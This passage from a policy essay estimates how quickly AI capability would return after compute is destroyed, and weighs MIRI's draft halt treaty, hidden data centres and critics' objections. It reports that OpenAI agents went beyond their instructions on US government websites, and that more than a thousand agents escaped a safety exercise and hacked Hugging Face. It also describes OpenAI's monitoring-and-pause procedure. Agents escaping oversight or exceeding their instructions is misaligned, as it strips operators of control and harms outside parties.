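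f × g^t = 1, so t = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

If 1% of the compute survives and g is 3, the capability returns after 4.61 / 1.10 ≈ 4.2 years.

Scher and colleagues take the threefold yearly gain from a 2024 study. A more recent estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is about twice as high. The paper combines many tests of AI models into one scale of capability. On that scale, better methods add about 0.297 points a year if training compute stays the same, while multiplying the compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 points. A year of better methods is therefore worth 0.297 / 0.168 ≈ 1.77 such multiplications, or about a sixfold increase in compute (e^1.77 ≈ 6). A second method in the paper, which looks at the models that were most capable when they were released, gives a gain of about ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40.

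| Compute that survives | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |
| 1% | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 0.1% | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3.1 years |

At the central estimate of 6, AI development would take about two and a half years to return to its old level after the destruction of 99% of the world's AI compute. The delay compared with an undisturbed industry would be longer, because the compute used in the largest training runs has also been growing about fivefold a year. This calculation excludes the price of running finished models, which has fallen even faster than the cost of training them, because it measures only how cheaply people can use existing models.

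The formula leaves out two effects. Factories could replace some of the chips, which would shorten the delay. But researchers also need compute to test new methods, so with 1% of it left they would probably make slower progress, which would lengthen the delay.

The gain also depends on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, with the improvement in very small training runs. At 10^16 FLOP, it may have been only 20-fold over the same period, or 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, the capability would take 15 years to return. But today's largest runs use ten billion times as much compute, so even developers with 1% of present compute would be working at a scale where methods have improved much faster.

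The formula helps explain why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as hardware. If progress is sixfold a year (g = 6), destroying nine-tenths of the remaining 1% would add only 1.3 years, while slowing progress to 1.5-fold a year would add almost nine. The draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is about 1% of the compute used in the largest training runs, so without research restrictions, developers who obeyed it could match today's largest runs in about 2.6 years.

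Uranium enrichment has no equivalent of g, because no invention can reduce the separative work needed for a given amount of weapon-grade uranium. Centrifuges do that work much more cheaply than gaseous diffusion, but a country left with 1% of its enrichment capacity would still take a hundred times as long to make the same amount.

### The case against

Some critics would say that MIRI's draft leaves too much intact. As long as the chips exist, a government that abandons the agreement could start a banned training run almost at once, even if others noticed quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules, first with sanctions and then, if necessary, by disrupting the project in other ways. This might work against a small country, but it is much less convincing if the United States or China breaks the rules.

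The draft's inspection procedure adds to that doubt. Inspecting a suspected site requires a consensus of the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would still have its intelligence services, and a refusal would be a warning, but inspectors could not resolve the suspicion.

Enforcement might also fail because of hidden data centres. If an owner actively conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites can reliably find clusters of 10,000, but that is more than 600 times MIRI's limit of 16. To enforce the limit, governments would need sales records, interviews, police powers and informants, and Scher and colleagues expect this to be difficult. Enforcement also gets harder every year as training methods improve. A capability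 that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take only 16 in about eight years if training efficiency triples each year (g = 3), or in about five years if it grows sixfold each year (g = 6).

Other critics object to the control that such an agreement would give governments over research and computing. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse centralised chips and lists of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because a few people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Their argument depends on the belief that superintelligence may arrive soon. Someone who doubts this would think the agreement does large and certain harm, including the loss of useful AI, to protect against an uncertain danger.

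The most powerful opponent of a halt is President Trump. In September 2026 he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). MIRI's own figures support part of his argument, since Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but it does not apply to a joint halt that both countries can check.

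France could act alone because it had more fissile material than it needed. No leading AI company or government has said that it has more AI capability than it needs. OpenAI says it wants compatible international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop", which is closer to asking for a treaty than to acting alone as France did.

### An eleven-day pause and a permanent release

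OpenAI did briefly stop training on its own. On 25 September 2026, it disclosed that over the summer its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, they had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Hours later, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. It expected to pause again as AI developed.

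Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, after an 11-day suspension, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). That puts the start on 20 September, although Condon reported that the decision came after the disclosure on the 25th. If the earlier date is right, the pause was almost half over before the public heard about it. OpenAI set the condition for restarting and decided when it had met that condition.

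OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks that summer, after more than a thousand of its agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models. Fortune (2026) describes the procedures that followed. Automatic monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run. OpenAI can therefore stop a run within about an hour, and it can presumably restart one almost as quickly.

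Both pauses are on the lowest rung of the ladder of shutdowns, alongside the 1994 shutdown of the Yongbyon reactor, because OpenAI kept its chips, weights and staff. Keeping them was reasonable because OpenAI intended to improve security and then continue, but it would be a poor way to assure another country that training had ended.

Publishing a model's weights, by contrast, cannot be undone. In 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the limit in MIRI's draft. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone could download and keep these models, and the copies would still work on other people's machines even if both companies closed and destroyed all their chips.

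Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained above the 10^24 FLOP limit by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. They accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, but they would ban more than 10^23 FLOP of additional training on older models to prevent large improvements. A cluster of 16 H100s, small enough to escape monitoring, could reach that limit in about ten weeks.

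One assessment in August 2025 was that existing models were probably too weak to contribute much to creating superintelligence. Models have become far more capable since then, so a government that wanted a halt now would have to reassess every set of released weights.
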